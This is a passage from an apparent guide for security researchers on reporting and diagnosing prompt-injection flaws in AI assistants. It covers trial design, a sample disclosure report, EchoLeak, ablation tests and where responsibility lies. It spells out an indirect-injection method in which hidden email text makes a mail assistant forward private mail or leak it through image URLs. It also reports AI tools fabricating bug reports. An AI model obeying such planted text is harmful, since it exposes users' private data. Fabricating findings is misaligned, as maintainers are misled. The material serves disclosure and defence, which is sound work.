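
If a model leaks data in only some runs, the report has to include the leak rate. The finder can get a reliable figure by deciding on the procedure before the first trial, as in the following version of the email case.

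Suppose the assistant summarises each new message when it arrives. Using two test accounts as before, the finder puts ten invented messages in the customer's mailbox. One contains a made-up phrase that appears nowhere else. The finder then uses the other account to send the customer a delivery notice containing text that a human reader cannot see, which instructs the assistant to send the customer's other mail to the sender. The finder decides in advance to count a trial as a leak if the made-up phrase reaches the sender's mailbox within five minutes. Two people applying this rule would count the same trials as leaks, but they might disagree if they had to judge whether a summary looked suspicious.

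Every trial needs a fresh session. If the assistant remembers earlier messages, one leak may make the next more likely, so 20 trials provide less evidence than 20 independent ones would. The finder therefore turns memory off, restores the mailbox to its original state after each trial and keeps all other settings the same. Someone who tests through a programming interface can often set the *temperature*, which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. The temperature should stay at the product's normal value, even if another value produces more leaks.

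The finder also needs a *control condition*, a set of trials that differ only in the suspected cause. Without it, the vendor could argue that the assistant forwards mail for some unrelated reason, such as a badly designed reply feature. Here the control is the same delivery notice without the hidden text. The finder runs 20 trials of each kind, alternating between them so that any change the vendor makes to the model halfway through affects both about equally.

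The report should include all 40 trials. Stopping early after a run of leaks, or leaving out trials in which the assistant ignored the hidden text, would be misleading. A trial that fails for an unrelated reason, such as a lost connection, stays in the log with a note.

The assistant leaks in 14 of the 20 trials with the hidden text and in none of the 20 without it. If the hidden text made no difference, the chance of all 14 leaks falling in the hidden-text group would be less than two in a million.

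The observed success rate is 70 per cent, but another 20 trials might give 60 or 80. A *confidence interval* shows which true rates are compatible with the result. The Wilson interval, a method from 1927, suits small numbers of trials. If the true rate is p, then in about 95 per cent of experiments the observed share will lie within 1.96 standard errors of p. The standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where n is the number of trials. The interval contains every value of p for which the observed share lies within that distance. For 14 leaks in 20 trials, the two ends of the interval therefore satisfy this equation:

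(0.7 − p)² = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 20

Multiplying out and collecting the terms gives a quadratic equation:

1.192p² − 1.592p + 0.49 = 0

Its solutions are about 0.48 and 0.85, so the 95 per cent interval runs from 48 to 85 per cent. For the control, the finder replaces 0.7 with 0 and gets an interval from 0 to 16 per cent. Twenty trials without a leak do not prove that the ordinary notice never causes one, but the two intervals are far apart.

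Many textbooks give a simpler formula, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT) and calculates the standard error from the observed share. For 14 of 20 it gives 50 to 90 per cent, which is close enough. For 0 of 20 it gives an interval from 0 to 0, which wrongly implies that a leak is impossible. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against this error and considers the Wilson interval as one alternative.

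The interval also matters for OpenAI's rule that an injection must work at least 50 per cent of the time. An observed rate of 70 per cent meets the rule, but a triager could object that the true rate might be 48 per cent. A new batch of 40 trials with 28 leaks would answer the objection, because it would give an interval of 55 to 82 per cent, all of it above 50. When the rate is not close to a threshold, extra trials seldom change what the vendor should do.

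A confidence interval accounts only for chance. The rate could still differ with other wording, in a fuller mailbox or after the next change to the model.

### What counted as evidence at DEF CON 32

The trial of coordinated flaw disclosure that Cattell's group had planned took place at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A model card stated what OLMo was for, and a second model, WildGuard, was supposed to screen out harmful requests and answers. Participants could earn a bounty by giving enough evidence that the system did not behave as the card said. They submitted 200 reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

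A panel from the institute and its partners judged each report on whether the problem was important, whether the data supported the claim, and whether the behaviour contradicted the documentation. It sent most reports back at the first check, most often because the participant had shown one example of a known weakness and no wider pattern. A single harmful answer may indicate a general failure, but the participant may have picked it out from many good ones.

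During the first day, the panel set payments of $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, so the panel stopped paying for single ones at the end of the day. One security engineer found both the early rejections and the new rule frustrating. After several conversations with the panel, he learned to build systematic demonstrations and earned $2,350, the largest part for the best body of work.

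The software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide the trials in which OLMo had behaved well. Spot checks still found reports whose arguments did not match their data. A finder who works alone has no such independent record, and the nearest substitute is to fix the number of trials in advance and attach all of them to the report.

The exercise also showed how much a setting can matter. While processing reports, the organisers discovered that they had connected WildGuard more permissively than they intended. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system passed the request back to OLMo with an instruction to refuse, but OLMo did not always refuse. The participants could not see this setup, although many of their reports were partly about its effects.

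Another participant, a policy researcher, found that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong, and that the model card could be read as permitting this. The organisers changed the card to rule out legal advice, which gave users a warning but left the model unchanged.

*We Need to Integrate and Unify for AI Security*, an organiser's account, concludes that this way of handling reports does not scale, because one report can require changes to the model card, the tests that support it and the model itself. Staff beside the participants also explained what a good report looked like, and few companies could offer that help through an online form.

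The panel's demand for a pattern makes sense for claims about how a model generally behaves, but it would be too strict for data leaks. One confirmed transfer of a customer's mail to a stranger shows a vulnerability, even if the other 99 trials leaked nothing. The success rate helps the vendor reproduce the leak and judge its urgency, but a finder with one well-documented leak should report it immediately and send the statistics later.

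### What to leave out

The vendor needs proof that data leaked, but seldom needs a copy of the data. In the mail-assistant test, the finder invented all the messages, so there is nothing to redact. If a test accidentally exposes a real person's details, the finder should replace them in the report with a label such as "[customer's phone number]" and note the redaction. Finders should also search their logs for their own passwords and access keys, which recording tools often capture.

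It is worth checking who will be able to read the report. Since 26 October 2026, the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, have asked for reports of low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in a public tracker, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner* by Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project. Anything a finder attaches there is immediately public.

If a model produces hazardous output, such as working instructions for a weapon, the report should give the topic, say how complete the answer was and explain how the finder judged this. It should leave out the output itself. The vendor can usually use the conversation identifier to find the full answer in its logs. If the finder ran a downloaded model and no such log exists, they should ask the vendor for a secure channel before sending anything.

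Child sexual abuse material must never go into a report, whether as an attachment, a screenshot or a link. Possessing or sending it can be a crime whatever the purpose, and this may apply to synthetic images too. Longpre and colleagues found guidance on this in only one of the 12 systems they compared, the AI Incident Database. The child-safety specialists they consulted recommended sending evidence only to the proper authorities, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, and following their instructions. Some also wanted to remove free-text boxes from such reports, because a detailed description could amount to distributing illegal content. A finder who comes across such material should stop testing, make no copies and not try to reproduce the result. The authority can advise on anything already stored on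 the finder's computer.

### Reports written with AI

An AI tool can now write a report much faster than a person can check it. Stenberg's talk slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), quote an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, before any fixes. Ellis (2026), in *Needle problem?*, estimates that both useful and useless submissions have increased about tenfold, and notes that vendors designed their triage queues never to miss a real flaw.

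The worst reports describe things that never happened. In the same slides, Stenberg examines a report in which the AI had made up the faulty function, the crash, and the debugging session that supposedly recorded the crash. Such a report can take a long time to reject because, as *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) explains, readers tend to take clear, well-organised writing as a sign that the content is right. The survey also describes a less obvious problem, in which a model presents a vulnerability as new although the developers quietly fixed it years earlier.

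For curl, the problem changed during 2026. Its maintainers asked reporters to declare their use of AI, but according to LWN, people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. The maintainers ended the project's bounty at the start of February. By April, as Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos*, almost every report involved AI, but 15 to 16 per cent described confirmed vulnerabilities, about the same share as before the flood began. In May, Willison (2026) quoted him saying curl received more than one report a day, four to five times as many as in 2024. In the autumn, Stenberg wrote that invented reports had practically disappeared.

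The better reports are still a burden, because each takes hours or days to assess and AI tools often mistake ordinary bugs for vulnerabilities. In November Anthropic's scanning service for open-source code sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three were not bugs. The remaining report had the facts backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described. The maintainers had recently raised their standard for low-severity vulnerabilities, which reduced the number they confirmed. The same service had found one of curl's most serious vulnerabilities in a long time, so ignoring AI-assisted reports would be dangerous.

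Google had a worse experience. When it paused part of its open-source programme in October, it said that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid, as Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. Google was still paying for reports and curl was not, which may explain the difference. The two may also count ordinary bugs differently. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) examined 120,918 bug reports across 101 open-source projects and found that maintainers did more to validate reports that people had prepared with AI, but followed up less on those in which AI had discovered the bug.

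These figures all concern ordinary code. An unverified report about an AI product may be even harder to dismiss. A maintainer can check whether a function named in a report exists, but a few failed attempts to reproduce a chatbot's behaviour are only weak evidence that the report is false. The finder's log of trials therefore matters more than it would for ordinary software.

When the curl project announced the end of its bug bounty, it told people never to report a bug "unless you understand it - and can reproduce it", according to ITPro. A finder who uses an AI tool should run the steps and write the opening paragraph themselves, and delete every statement they cannot confirm. Stenberg recommends a human-written opening because AI-written reports run to hundreds of lines and repeat themselves.

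### A model report

In the mail-assistant case, the finder could send the integrator this report. The names, dates and quotation are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A stranger who sends one email can receive text from a customer's other messages, and the customer doesn't have to click anything. |
| Product | Example Mail Assistant, version 4.2 |
| Model version | The settings page says "Example Model 3". Exact version unknown. |
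| Access path | Website, in an ordinary customer account |
| Region | Ireland |
| Settings | Default, except that memory was off. By default, the assistant summarises new mail and can send messages without asking. |
| Date and time | 12 November 2026, 09:05 to 14:20 UTC. The log gives the time and message identifier of each trial. |
| Steps | 1. Open two accounts. 2. Put the ten attached messages in the customer's mailbox. One contains the phrase "copper heron 4471". 3. From the other account, send test message A, which contains the hidden text. 4. Wait five minutes and look for the phrase in the sender's mailbox. 5. Restore the customer's mailbox. 6. Repeat with test message B, which is identical but has no hidden text. Alternate A and B until each has had 20 trials. |
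| Result | Message A caused a leak in 14 of 20 trials (70%; 95% Wilson interval 48% to 85%). Message B caused none in 20 (0% to 16%). The log includes every trial. |
| Expected behaviour | The help page "Your privacy" says, "The assistant asks you before it shares your mail." |
| Effect | The full text of a private message reached an outside address. The test used invented data only. |
| Who could exploit it | Anyone who knows a customer's email address |
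| Other products affected | Not tested. Other products that use the same model may have the same flaw. |
| Public status | Not public, and nobody else knows. The finder would like to agree on a publication date. |
| Attachments | Ten mailbox messages, test messages A and B, the complete input and output of all 40 trials, and the log |
| Use of AI | An AI tool formatted the log. The finder ran every trial and checked every entry. |

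## Finding and explaining the root cause

A vendor can stop a reported attack without fixing the condition that made it possible. In the mail-assistant case, the integrator could block the exact wording of the finder's hidden text, but a stranger who phrased it differently could still read the customer's mail. A finder who explains why the attack works makes such a narrow fix less likely, and can learn a good deal about the cause without seeing the product's code.

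### Symptom, mechanism and root cause

The *symptom* is the visible harm, here a phrase from a private message reaching a stranger. The *mechanism* is the series of steps that leads to it. In this case, the assistant reads the stranger's email, obeys the text hidden in it, looks up another message and sends out its contents. The *root cause* is the condition in the design, code, training or default settings whose removal would stop the reported case and its *variants*, the other vulnerabilities that the same condition makes possible.

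Based on this definition, the finder can test a candidate condition by removing it, then trying the reported attack and several variants. If the reported attack fails but a variant still works, the candidate was only one step in the mechanism. This test can become circular because the definition of a variant mentions the root cause. The finder can avoid this by choosing the variants before the test. Each should break the same rule as the original attack and differ from it in one step, such as the wording or the route by which the data leaves.

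Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, used a similar test to compare automatic repair tools. For each vulnerability, they wrote several attacks with the same cause, and a repair passed only if it stopped them all and left the normal functions working. They discarded any attack that the developers' official repair didn't stop. A finder should keep those attacks, because the vendor most needs to hear about them.

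Every prompt injection is possible because a language model reads its whole input as a single sequence of text. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes widely used lists of software risks, said at a conference in June that no reliable mechanism separates the authority of the developer's instructions, the user's request and the content an agent retrieves (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). An integrator can't remove that condition. The finder should still mention it, and then name the deepest condition that the recipient can change, such as the assistant's freedom to search the whole mailbox while it reads a stranger's email.

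MITRE's *CVE → CWE Mapping "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* helps with the wording by separating a weakness from what the attacker needs and what the attacker gains. "Unauthenticated remote attacker" describes a prerequisite, "execute malicious code" describes an impact, and "missing authentication" describes a weakness. An engineer can work out what to change only from the weakness. "A stranger can read a customer's mail" is an impact, so it works well as the opening claim of a report but doesn't explain the cause.

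### Where the cause may lie

An AI product has several layers, and the same symptom can start in any of them. The table gives a possible fault in each layer of a mail assistant and a way to look for it from outside.

| Layer | Possible fault | What a finder can try |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model tends to obey anything written like an instruction | Choose a different model in the same product, if the settings allow it |
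| Assembly of the model's context | The product gives the model a stranger's email and the customer's request with no dependable mark between them | Vary where the text appears, such as the body or an attachment, and compare the results |
| Tool permissions | The assistant can search all mail when it needs to read only one message | Withdraw one permission and repeat |
| Display of output | The mail page loads pictures from any server that the assistant's answer names | Block remote images and repeat |
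| Default settings | The product summarises strangers' emails automatically | Change one setting and repeat |
| Ordinary code | The server hands over another customer's message when someone changes a number in a request | Attempt the same access without the model |
| Protocol design | A shared standard for connecting tools has no way to mark text as untrusted | Test a second product that follows the same standard |

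Some of these tests narrow down the cause more than others. Withdrawing a permission changes one thing, but switching to another model changes the training, the style of answer and perhaps the filters around it. If the attack fails on the new model, the finder knows that something about the model matters, but can't say what.

Ordinary code deserves an early check. Ma and colleagues collected 2,888 catalogued vulnerabilities from open-source AI components, and five researchers reconstructed the attacks by hand. Only 41 of the vulnerabilities required a language model to act. Another 75 affected software built around language models but could be exploited without any action by the model. In one case, a malicious model file could run an attacker's code while the Transformers library was loading it, before any model had produced output. The proportion may differ for hosted assistants, whose flaws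 are often never catalogued.

The 41 cases also show how much a product's security depends on what it does with a model's output. In 20 of them, software ran code or a formula that the model had written. Seven involved database queries, and seven involved tools that the model had chosen or whose inputs it had filled in. In four, a page displayed the model's output unsafely, and in the other three, the software that interpreted the output was at fault. Engineers can often fix these faults without retraining the model.

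An attack's name doesn't reliably identify the layer it comes from. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sorts 13 kinds of vulnerability by the component where they arise, because researchers use attack names inconsistently. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) compared five documented attacks and found that some with the same OWASP label came from different layers and needed entirely different defences. Five attacks are a small sample, but they are enough to show that a vendor can't tell from the label "prompt injection" alone which team should fix the problem.

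### Removing one condition at a time

To find out what an attack depends on, the finder removes one condition, leaves everything else unchanged and repeats the trials. *CausalArmor* (2026) describes a defence against prompt injection that applies the same idea inside a system, removing one piece of the model's input and measuring how much the likelihood of the model's output changes. Someone testing a hosted product usually can't see those likelihoods, but can count how often a given result occurs.

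In the earlier trials, the mail assistant leaked data by sending an email. The finder now turns off the assistant's permission to send, and the leak stops. Sending might be the cause, or it might be only one way for the data to get out. To find out, the finder writes new hidden text that asks the assistant to add a picture to its summary and include words from the customer's other mail in the picture's web address. When the mail page loads the picture, the request carries those words to a server the finder controls.

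The finder counts two outcomes separately. The assistant *obeys* if its summary refers to the requested picture, whether or not the page loads it. Data *leaks* if the made-up phrase from the test mailbox reaches the server within five minutes. Each row of these invented results covers 20 trials, with sending turned off throughout.

| What the finder changed | Assistant obeyed | Data leaked |
|---|---|---|
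| Nothing | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Removed the hidden text | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Made the hidden text visible | 15 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Limited the assistant to the message it was summarising | 14 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Blocked remote images | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

With remote images blocked, no data leaves, but the assistant obeys the stranger about as often as before. The difference between 14 and 13 could easily be due to chance. Image loading is therefore how the data gets out in this attack, but it has little or nothing to do with why the assistant obeys. If the finder had counted only leaks, the last row would have looked like a complete fix.

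The third row shows that the attack works just as well when the customer can see the text, so the text's invisibility doesn't explain the attack. A filter that removes invisible text would stop the finder's message but leave the vulnerability open. The fourth row shows that the leak also depends on the assistant's access to other mail.

Blocking images and limiting access each stop the reported leak, so the finder applies the root-cause test to both. A suitable variant is an email that makes the assistant announce a false payment deadline in its summary. It breaks the same rule, that a stranger must not control the assistant, but it needs no exit route or private data. With images blocked and access limited, the false deadline still appears in 12 of 20 summaries, so neither image loading nor broad access is the root cause. In all the successful attacks, the assistant takes text from a stranger's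 email as an instruction, which suggests that the deeper cause is the mixing of instructions with data. The finder can't remove that mixing from outside, so this is an inference that the integrator would have to confirm.

The developer Simon Willison has a well-known rule of thumb for such cases, the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Removing any one of them should prevent data theft. Fogel considers the rule helpful for limiting damage but warns that researchers have already shown attacks that work with only two of the three. The false deadline needs only untrusted content, because it is meant to mislead the customer.

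Removing one condition at a time can mislead a finder when an attack has two ways to leak data. Suppose the assistant can both send mail and load images, and the hidden text asks it to use whichever works. Blocking only images would leave the leak rate unchanged, and so would blocking only mail, so the finder might wrongly conclude that neither matters. Testing every combination would settle the question, but it takes many more trials. With five conditions, removing them singly takes 6 batches, including one with nothing removed, while testing every combination takes 2⁵ = 32. At 20 trials a batch, that is 120 trials or 640. A practical compromise is to remove conditions singly first, and then to remove in pairs those that could stand in for each other.

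The finder can also easily remove more than one thing by accident. For example, a browser extension that blocks images may block other parts of the page too. The finder should therefore record exactly how they removed each condition. They should also repeat the unchanged batch at the end, in case the vendor has changed the model in the meantime.

### EchoLeak: several gaps and one deeper cause

The best-documented real case of this kind is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their company's email, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Security, an AI security start-up, found it in January 2025. In the attack, an outsider sends an employee an ordinary-looking email that contains instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot about a related subject, it retrieves the email along with internal documents, follows the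 instructions and puts private information in the web address of an image. The employee's device then requests the image automatically, which sends the information out. Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers, so it was a vulnerability and not an incident.

Microsoft had put safeguards at several points along this path. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the finders' account, describes a main chain of three vulnerabilities, each of which defeated one safeguard.

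| Safeguard | Intended effect | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on incoming text | Keep injected instructions away from the model | It missed instructions that read as if they were meant for the human recipient |
| Removal of outside links | Keep Copilot's answers from pointing to an attacker's server | It recognised some ways of writing a link and missed others |
| List of approved image servers | Stop the page from contacting unknown servers | An approved Microsoft service would fetch outside addresses on request |

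The second and third weaknesses are ordinary web security faults, which an engineer could have found and fixed without knowing anything about language models. Each deserved its own fix, but neither passes the test for a root cause. Aim had also built weaker versions of the attack, in which the employee had to click a link or accept an invitation to a shared site. Fixing only the approved service used in the final version would have left both working.

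The finders called the deeper problem an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted input makes a model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. Ravia argues that "prompt injection" is too broad a name to guide a defence, and compares it with "buffer overflow", a family of faults in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Engineers who identified one type, the stack overflow, could build a specific protection against it. The comparison is a fair argument for precise names, but "scope violation" describes what happens during the attack, so by MITRE's distinction it is closer to the mechanism than to the weakness. Aim also sells a product to prevent scope violations, which gave it a commercial reason to establish the term.

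Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, came closer to a root cause in an interview for *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). He said the basic design flaw is that agents use trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process", and that the remedy is either added controls or a design that separates the two kinds of data more clearly.

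According to Gruss, Microsoft tried a fix in April 2025 but discovered additional security issues around the vulnerability in May. It completed the repair on its own servers that month, and Aim published in June. Gruss said five months was very long for such a case, partly because it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the new kind of vulnerability to them. Neither Gruss nor Ravia gives a technical reason why the April fix was incomplete. It may have closed one gap and left others, since Aim had found several chains and further vulnerabilities beyond the main three, but only Microsoft could confirm this.

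In *EchoLeak*, a later academic case study, Reddy and Gujral (2025) compared possible defences with the steps of the attack. They expected a strict list of approved servers to prevent the automatic leak but do nothing about the scope violation. They expected separating trusted from untrusted text to address the scope violation, but not to guarantee on its own that no data could leave. In their table, only human approval covers both. They worked from public information and ran no tests, so these are reasoned predictions, but they agree with the mail-assistant trials, where blocking images stopped the leak and left the assistant's obedience almost unchanged.

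EchoLeak took a new route past Microsoft's safeguards, but its cause was familiar. Ravia presents it as the first attack on a major AI application that needed no click and caused concrete damage. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. A vendor that had studied the causes of those earlier attacks could have expected something similar.

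### Standard categories for AI causes

A finder can link a diagnosis to the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's catalogue of more than 900 kinds of weakness. Unlike a CVE number, a CWE number identifies a kind of fault that many products share. A vendor can use the category to search for similar faults and count how often it makes the same mistake.

The obvious candidate for the mail assistant is MITRE's *CWE-1427*, added to the catalogue in November 2024. It covers products that build a model's prompt from outside data so that the model fails to distinguish a user's input from the developer's instructions. In the entry, "prompt injection" is a name for the attack rather than the weakness. According to the entry, the root cause may be a different weakness if the problem is a jailbreak or if the product builds prompts from third-party sources it should not have trusted. The latter can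 happen in indirect prompt injection, where the injected text arrives in an email or web page. The finder should therefore propose CWE-1427 as a possible category and also describe the condition in words.

Few records use the category. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists 19 vulnerabilities under it, the latest from August 2026. One reason may be that people tend to classify AI flaws by where the damage occurs. About two-thirds of the 41 cases that Ma and colleagues studied fell under older categories for injected code, commands or database queries.

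Both kinds of label can be correct for the same case. MITRE gives the example of a library that uses a language model to write database queries, in which a prompt injection could make the library run an attacker's code. One weakness is in how the library builds the prompt, and another is that it runs what the model writes. If the vendor fixed only the first, another successful injection could still run an attacker's code. A report on a case like this should list both labels in the order the attack reaches the weaknesses.

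MITRE rates cleaning user input as a highly effective remedy, which seems to conflict with Fogel's view that prompt injection remains unsolved. The entry's first example partly explains the difference. Its users enter the numbers of two CWE categories, so the program can reject anything that isn't in the right format. An email has no such format, and no simple rule can separate harmful sentences from normal ones. The finder should check whether the input has a fixed format before recommending input cleaning.

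### What an outsider cannot know

A finder testing a hosted product can change the inputs and some of the settings, but can't see the integrator's hidden instructions, how the product assembles the model's context, which filters ran, or how the model was trained. Two different faults in these hidden parts can produce the same results in every test the finder runs. Similarly, if the assistant stops obeying the finder's message after an update, the provider may have retrained the model, or the integrator may have added a filter that recognises that message.

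When asked why it complied, the assistant will usually give a fluent answer, but that answer is generated in the same way as the summary and is not a trace of the computation that led to the leak. The answer may be right, and it can suggest a test. For example, if the answer is that the email was marked urgent, the finder can remove the word "urgent" and run the trials again. Without such a test, the finder should not include the answer in the report as evidence of the cause.

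Researchers can go further with open models, whose internal values anyone can inspect and change, but they still have to distinguish a sign from a cause. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied whether small open models represent a command as an instruction to carry out or as data to process. A simple classifier could tell which from Qwen-2.5-7B's internal values, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even when the researchers reversed the link between formatting and role.

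They then changed the part of the internal values that corresponded to this distinction and watched which tool the model chose. In the middle layers they tested, 8 to 16, the change never altered the choice. In layers 18 to 22, it altered 82 to 98 per cent of choices. The researchers could therefore read the distinction in layers where changing it had little effect. These were simple choices between two tools, and the effects in longer simulated attacks also depended on which part of the text the researchers edited. A finder can't run this experiment on a hosted assistant, so any statement about what the model "thought" the email was should be presented as a guess.

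Published research can still make a guess more plausible. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that when the style of a text conflicts with the tags that mark its source, the model's internal representation of who is speaking follows the style. Text that sounds like a user's request can therefore gain some of a user's authority. This would explain why the mail assistant obeys a stranger, but nobody has examined the model inside that product.

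The report should make these levels of certainty visible. For the mail assistant, the finder could write the following.

| Status | Statement |
|---|---|
| Observation | With remote images blocked, the phrase reached the outside server in 0 of 20 trials, and the assistant followed the hidden text in 13 of 20. |
| Inference | Image loading is the exit route in this test. The deeper cause is that the assistant treats text in a stranger's email as instructions. |
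| Guess | The product may pass the email and the customer's request to the model without a dependable mark between them. |

The vendor's engineer can use this inference to choose the first internal test, which is to separate the email from the customer's request and repeat both the image attack and the false deadline.

### Whether finders should diagnose at all

The best evidence that finding the root cause matters comes from ordinary software. Google's Project Zero team studies *zero-days*, here meaning vulnerabilities that attackers used before a patch was available. Stone (2022), a member of the team, reported in June 2022 that at least 9 of the 18 zero-days detected so far that year were variants of vulnerabilities that vendors had already patched. Stone judged that more thorough patches and regression tests, which check that an old fault has not returned, could have prevented at least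 half of the 18.

Some of the earlier patches had blocked the path used in the demonstration but left the underlying fault in place. In one iPhone component, the patch checked whether a size was too large but not whether it was too small. A 2013 repair to WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser, was based on a correct diagnosis, but a change in 2016 undid it, and attackers were using the old fault by 2022.

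For all of 2022, Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) counted 17 variants among 41 zero-days, or 41 per cent, compared with 25 per cent in 2020. Eight of the 17 were variants of flaws that attackers had exploited in the previous two years. Google suggests that defenders may have become better at recognising variants, so the increase doesn't prove that patches got worse. The figures also leave out attacks that nobody detected.

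Newer totals do not show whether the problem has eased. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 but did not say how many were variants. The 2022 share is therefore best treated as a historical figure, and it covers browsers, phones and office software, not language models.

For AI products, the closest evidence is the repair experiment by Ma and colleagues. They gave automatic repair tools a description of each vulnerability but no hint of the solution. Depending on the tool, between 27 and 44 per cent of the failed attempts kept the software working but left part of the attack open. In one example, a chat program displayed text from the model without removing dangerous content. The tool added a check to the usual route by which messages reached the screen, which stopped three versions of the attack, but a fourth got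 through by another route. The developers' own repair worked because it cleaned everything just before display. Human engineers may do better than these tools, but they too are tempted to repair only the route shown in the report.

There are reasonable arguments against asking finders for any of this. The vendor has the code, the logs and the hidden instructions, and can determine in minutes what an outsider can only infer. A confident but mistaken diagnosis may send engineers to the wrong component. Maintainers who receive long AI-written reports have asked for concise ones. Removal tests also take time. The finder's first 40 trials took five and a quarter hours, so the 120 trials in this section would take almost 16 hours at that pace.

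These objections apply more to speculation than to removal tests. A row that records what happened with images blocked is an observation, and it saves the vendor work even if the finder's theory is wrong. Vendors also don't always use their better access. Google says that vendors often block only the path they were shown, and that researchers often don't follow up on how a patch works. Stone encourages vendors to share a planned fix with the finder early so that the finder can compare it with the root cause, which isn't possible if the finder has recorded only the symptom.

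The strongest objection is about time, and it is a reason to choose tests carefully. Two batches of 20 trials, one unchanged and one with images blocked, are enough to separate the exit route from the obedience, and they fit into a working day. The original report should not wait for them. When the next useful test requires the vendor's code, the finder can state the open question and leave it to the vendor.

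## Showing that the flaw lies with the provider and not the user

A vendor can accept a finder's account of the root cause and still close the report because it thinks the customer should have been more careful. In the mail-assistant case, the integrator might reply that the customer chose to let an AI read their mail. The finder then has to show that the integrator had a realistic way to prevent the leak and the customer did not. The "provider" is whichever company controls the feature that failed, which here is the integrator. How companies divide responsibility among themselves is a separate question, and a dispute in April 2026 over MCP, the standard for connecting models to outside tools, is a well-documented example.

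### Six premises

The argument has six premises, and the finder's trials already support most of them.

| Premise | Evidence in the mail-assistant case |
|---|---|
| The user did what the product invites | The customer switched on the assistant and received an email. The integrator sells the assistant for summarising new mail. |
| Someone else supplied the harmful input | The hidden text came from the stranger's account. The same notice without it caused no leak in 20 trials. |
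| The product crossed a stated or implied boundary | The help page promises that the assistant asks before it shares mail, and the assistant didn't ask. |
| The product had its default settings | Only memory differed from the default. |
| A careful user could not have noticed | A human reader can't see the text, and the assistant acts before the customer opens the message. |
| The provider can change the behaviour | The leak by email stopped when the assistant lost its permission to send. The leak by picture stopped when the assistant could read only the message it was summarising. |

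The origin of the input matters most. If the user supplied all of it, the user is the attacker, and the report needs a different argument.

The boundary is often harder to prove, because many companies never write down what their assistant will refuse to do. In that case, the finder can infer the boundary from how the product behaves elsewhere. If the assistant asks for confirmation before it deletes a message, a customer can reasonably expect it to do the same before it sends one to a stranger.

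The finder ran the trials with memory off, so the integrator could object that the leak depends on an unusual setting. A short batch of trials with memory on would prevent that objection.

The question of whether a careful user could have noticed applies after the attack as well as before it. In the EchoLeak attack, according to Fortune (2025), Microsoft 365 Copilot hid the source of the instructions, so the employee couldn't trace what had happened. A customer who can't see a leak afterwards can't learn from it or warn anyone. In the mail-assistant case, the finder should check whether the stolen message appears in the customer's "sent" folder and include the answer in the report.

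To show that the provider can change the behaviour, the finder needs to identify one practical change that would prevent the harm, even if it has drawbacks. If the integrator objects that constant requests for consent would annoy customers, the finder can propose a narrower rule, such as asking only when the assistant is about to write to an address the customer has never used.

A missing premise seldom defeats the whole argument, but it usually moves part of the responsibility to the user.

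### Replacing the user, then changing the product

Two comparisons help show how large that part is. The *careful-user comparison* keeps the product as it is and replaces the user with someone who reads warnings, keeps the default settings and uses the product for its advertised purpose. If the harm still happens, carelessness didn't cause it. The finder has in effect already run this comparison, because the test customer didn't click or open anything and the assistant still leaked mail in 14 of 20 trials.

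Leaving automatic summaries on does not make a customer careless. The integrator could object that a truly careful customer would have switched them off, but that standard is too strict because every customer would be careless just for using the product.

The *changed-product comparison* keeps the same user and alters the product. If the harm disappears, the company had a way to prevent it. The finder should also check that the altered product still summarises ordinary mail properly, because disabling the assistant entirely would prevent the harm too.

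In the mail-assistant tests, the finder made the changes with settings the customer could also use, so the integrator may argue that the customer should have used them. The best answer is the help page. A customer who has read there that the assistant always asks first has no reason to look for a setting that prevents it from acting without asking.

Together the comparisons have four possible results.

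| With a careful user, the harm | With a changed product, the harm | Who is probably responsible | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| remains | disappears | The provider | The mail assistant forwards private mail to a stranger |
| disappears | disappears | Both | A customer approves a message after a warning that leaves out the recipient |
| disappears | remains | The user | A caller persuades a customer to forward a letter, which the customer does by hand |
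| remains | remains | Another company, or nobody | The customer's email host has leaked the same messages |

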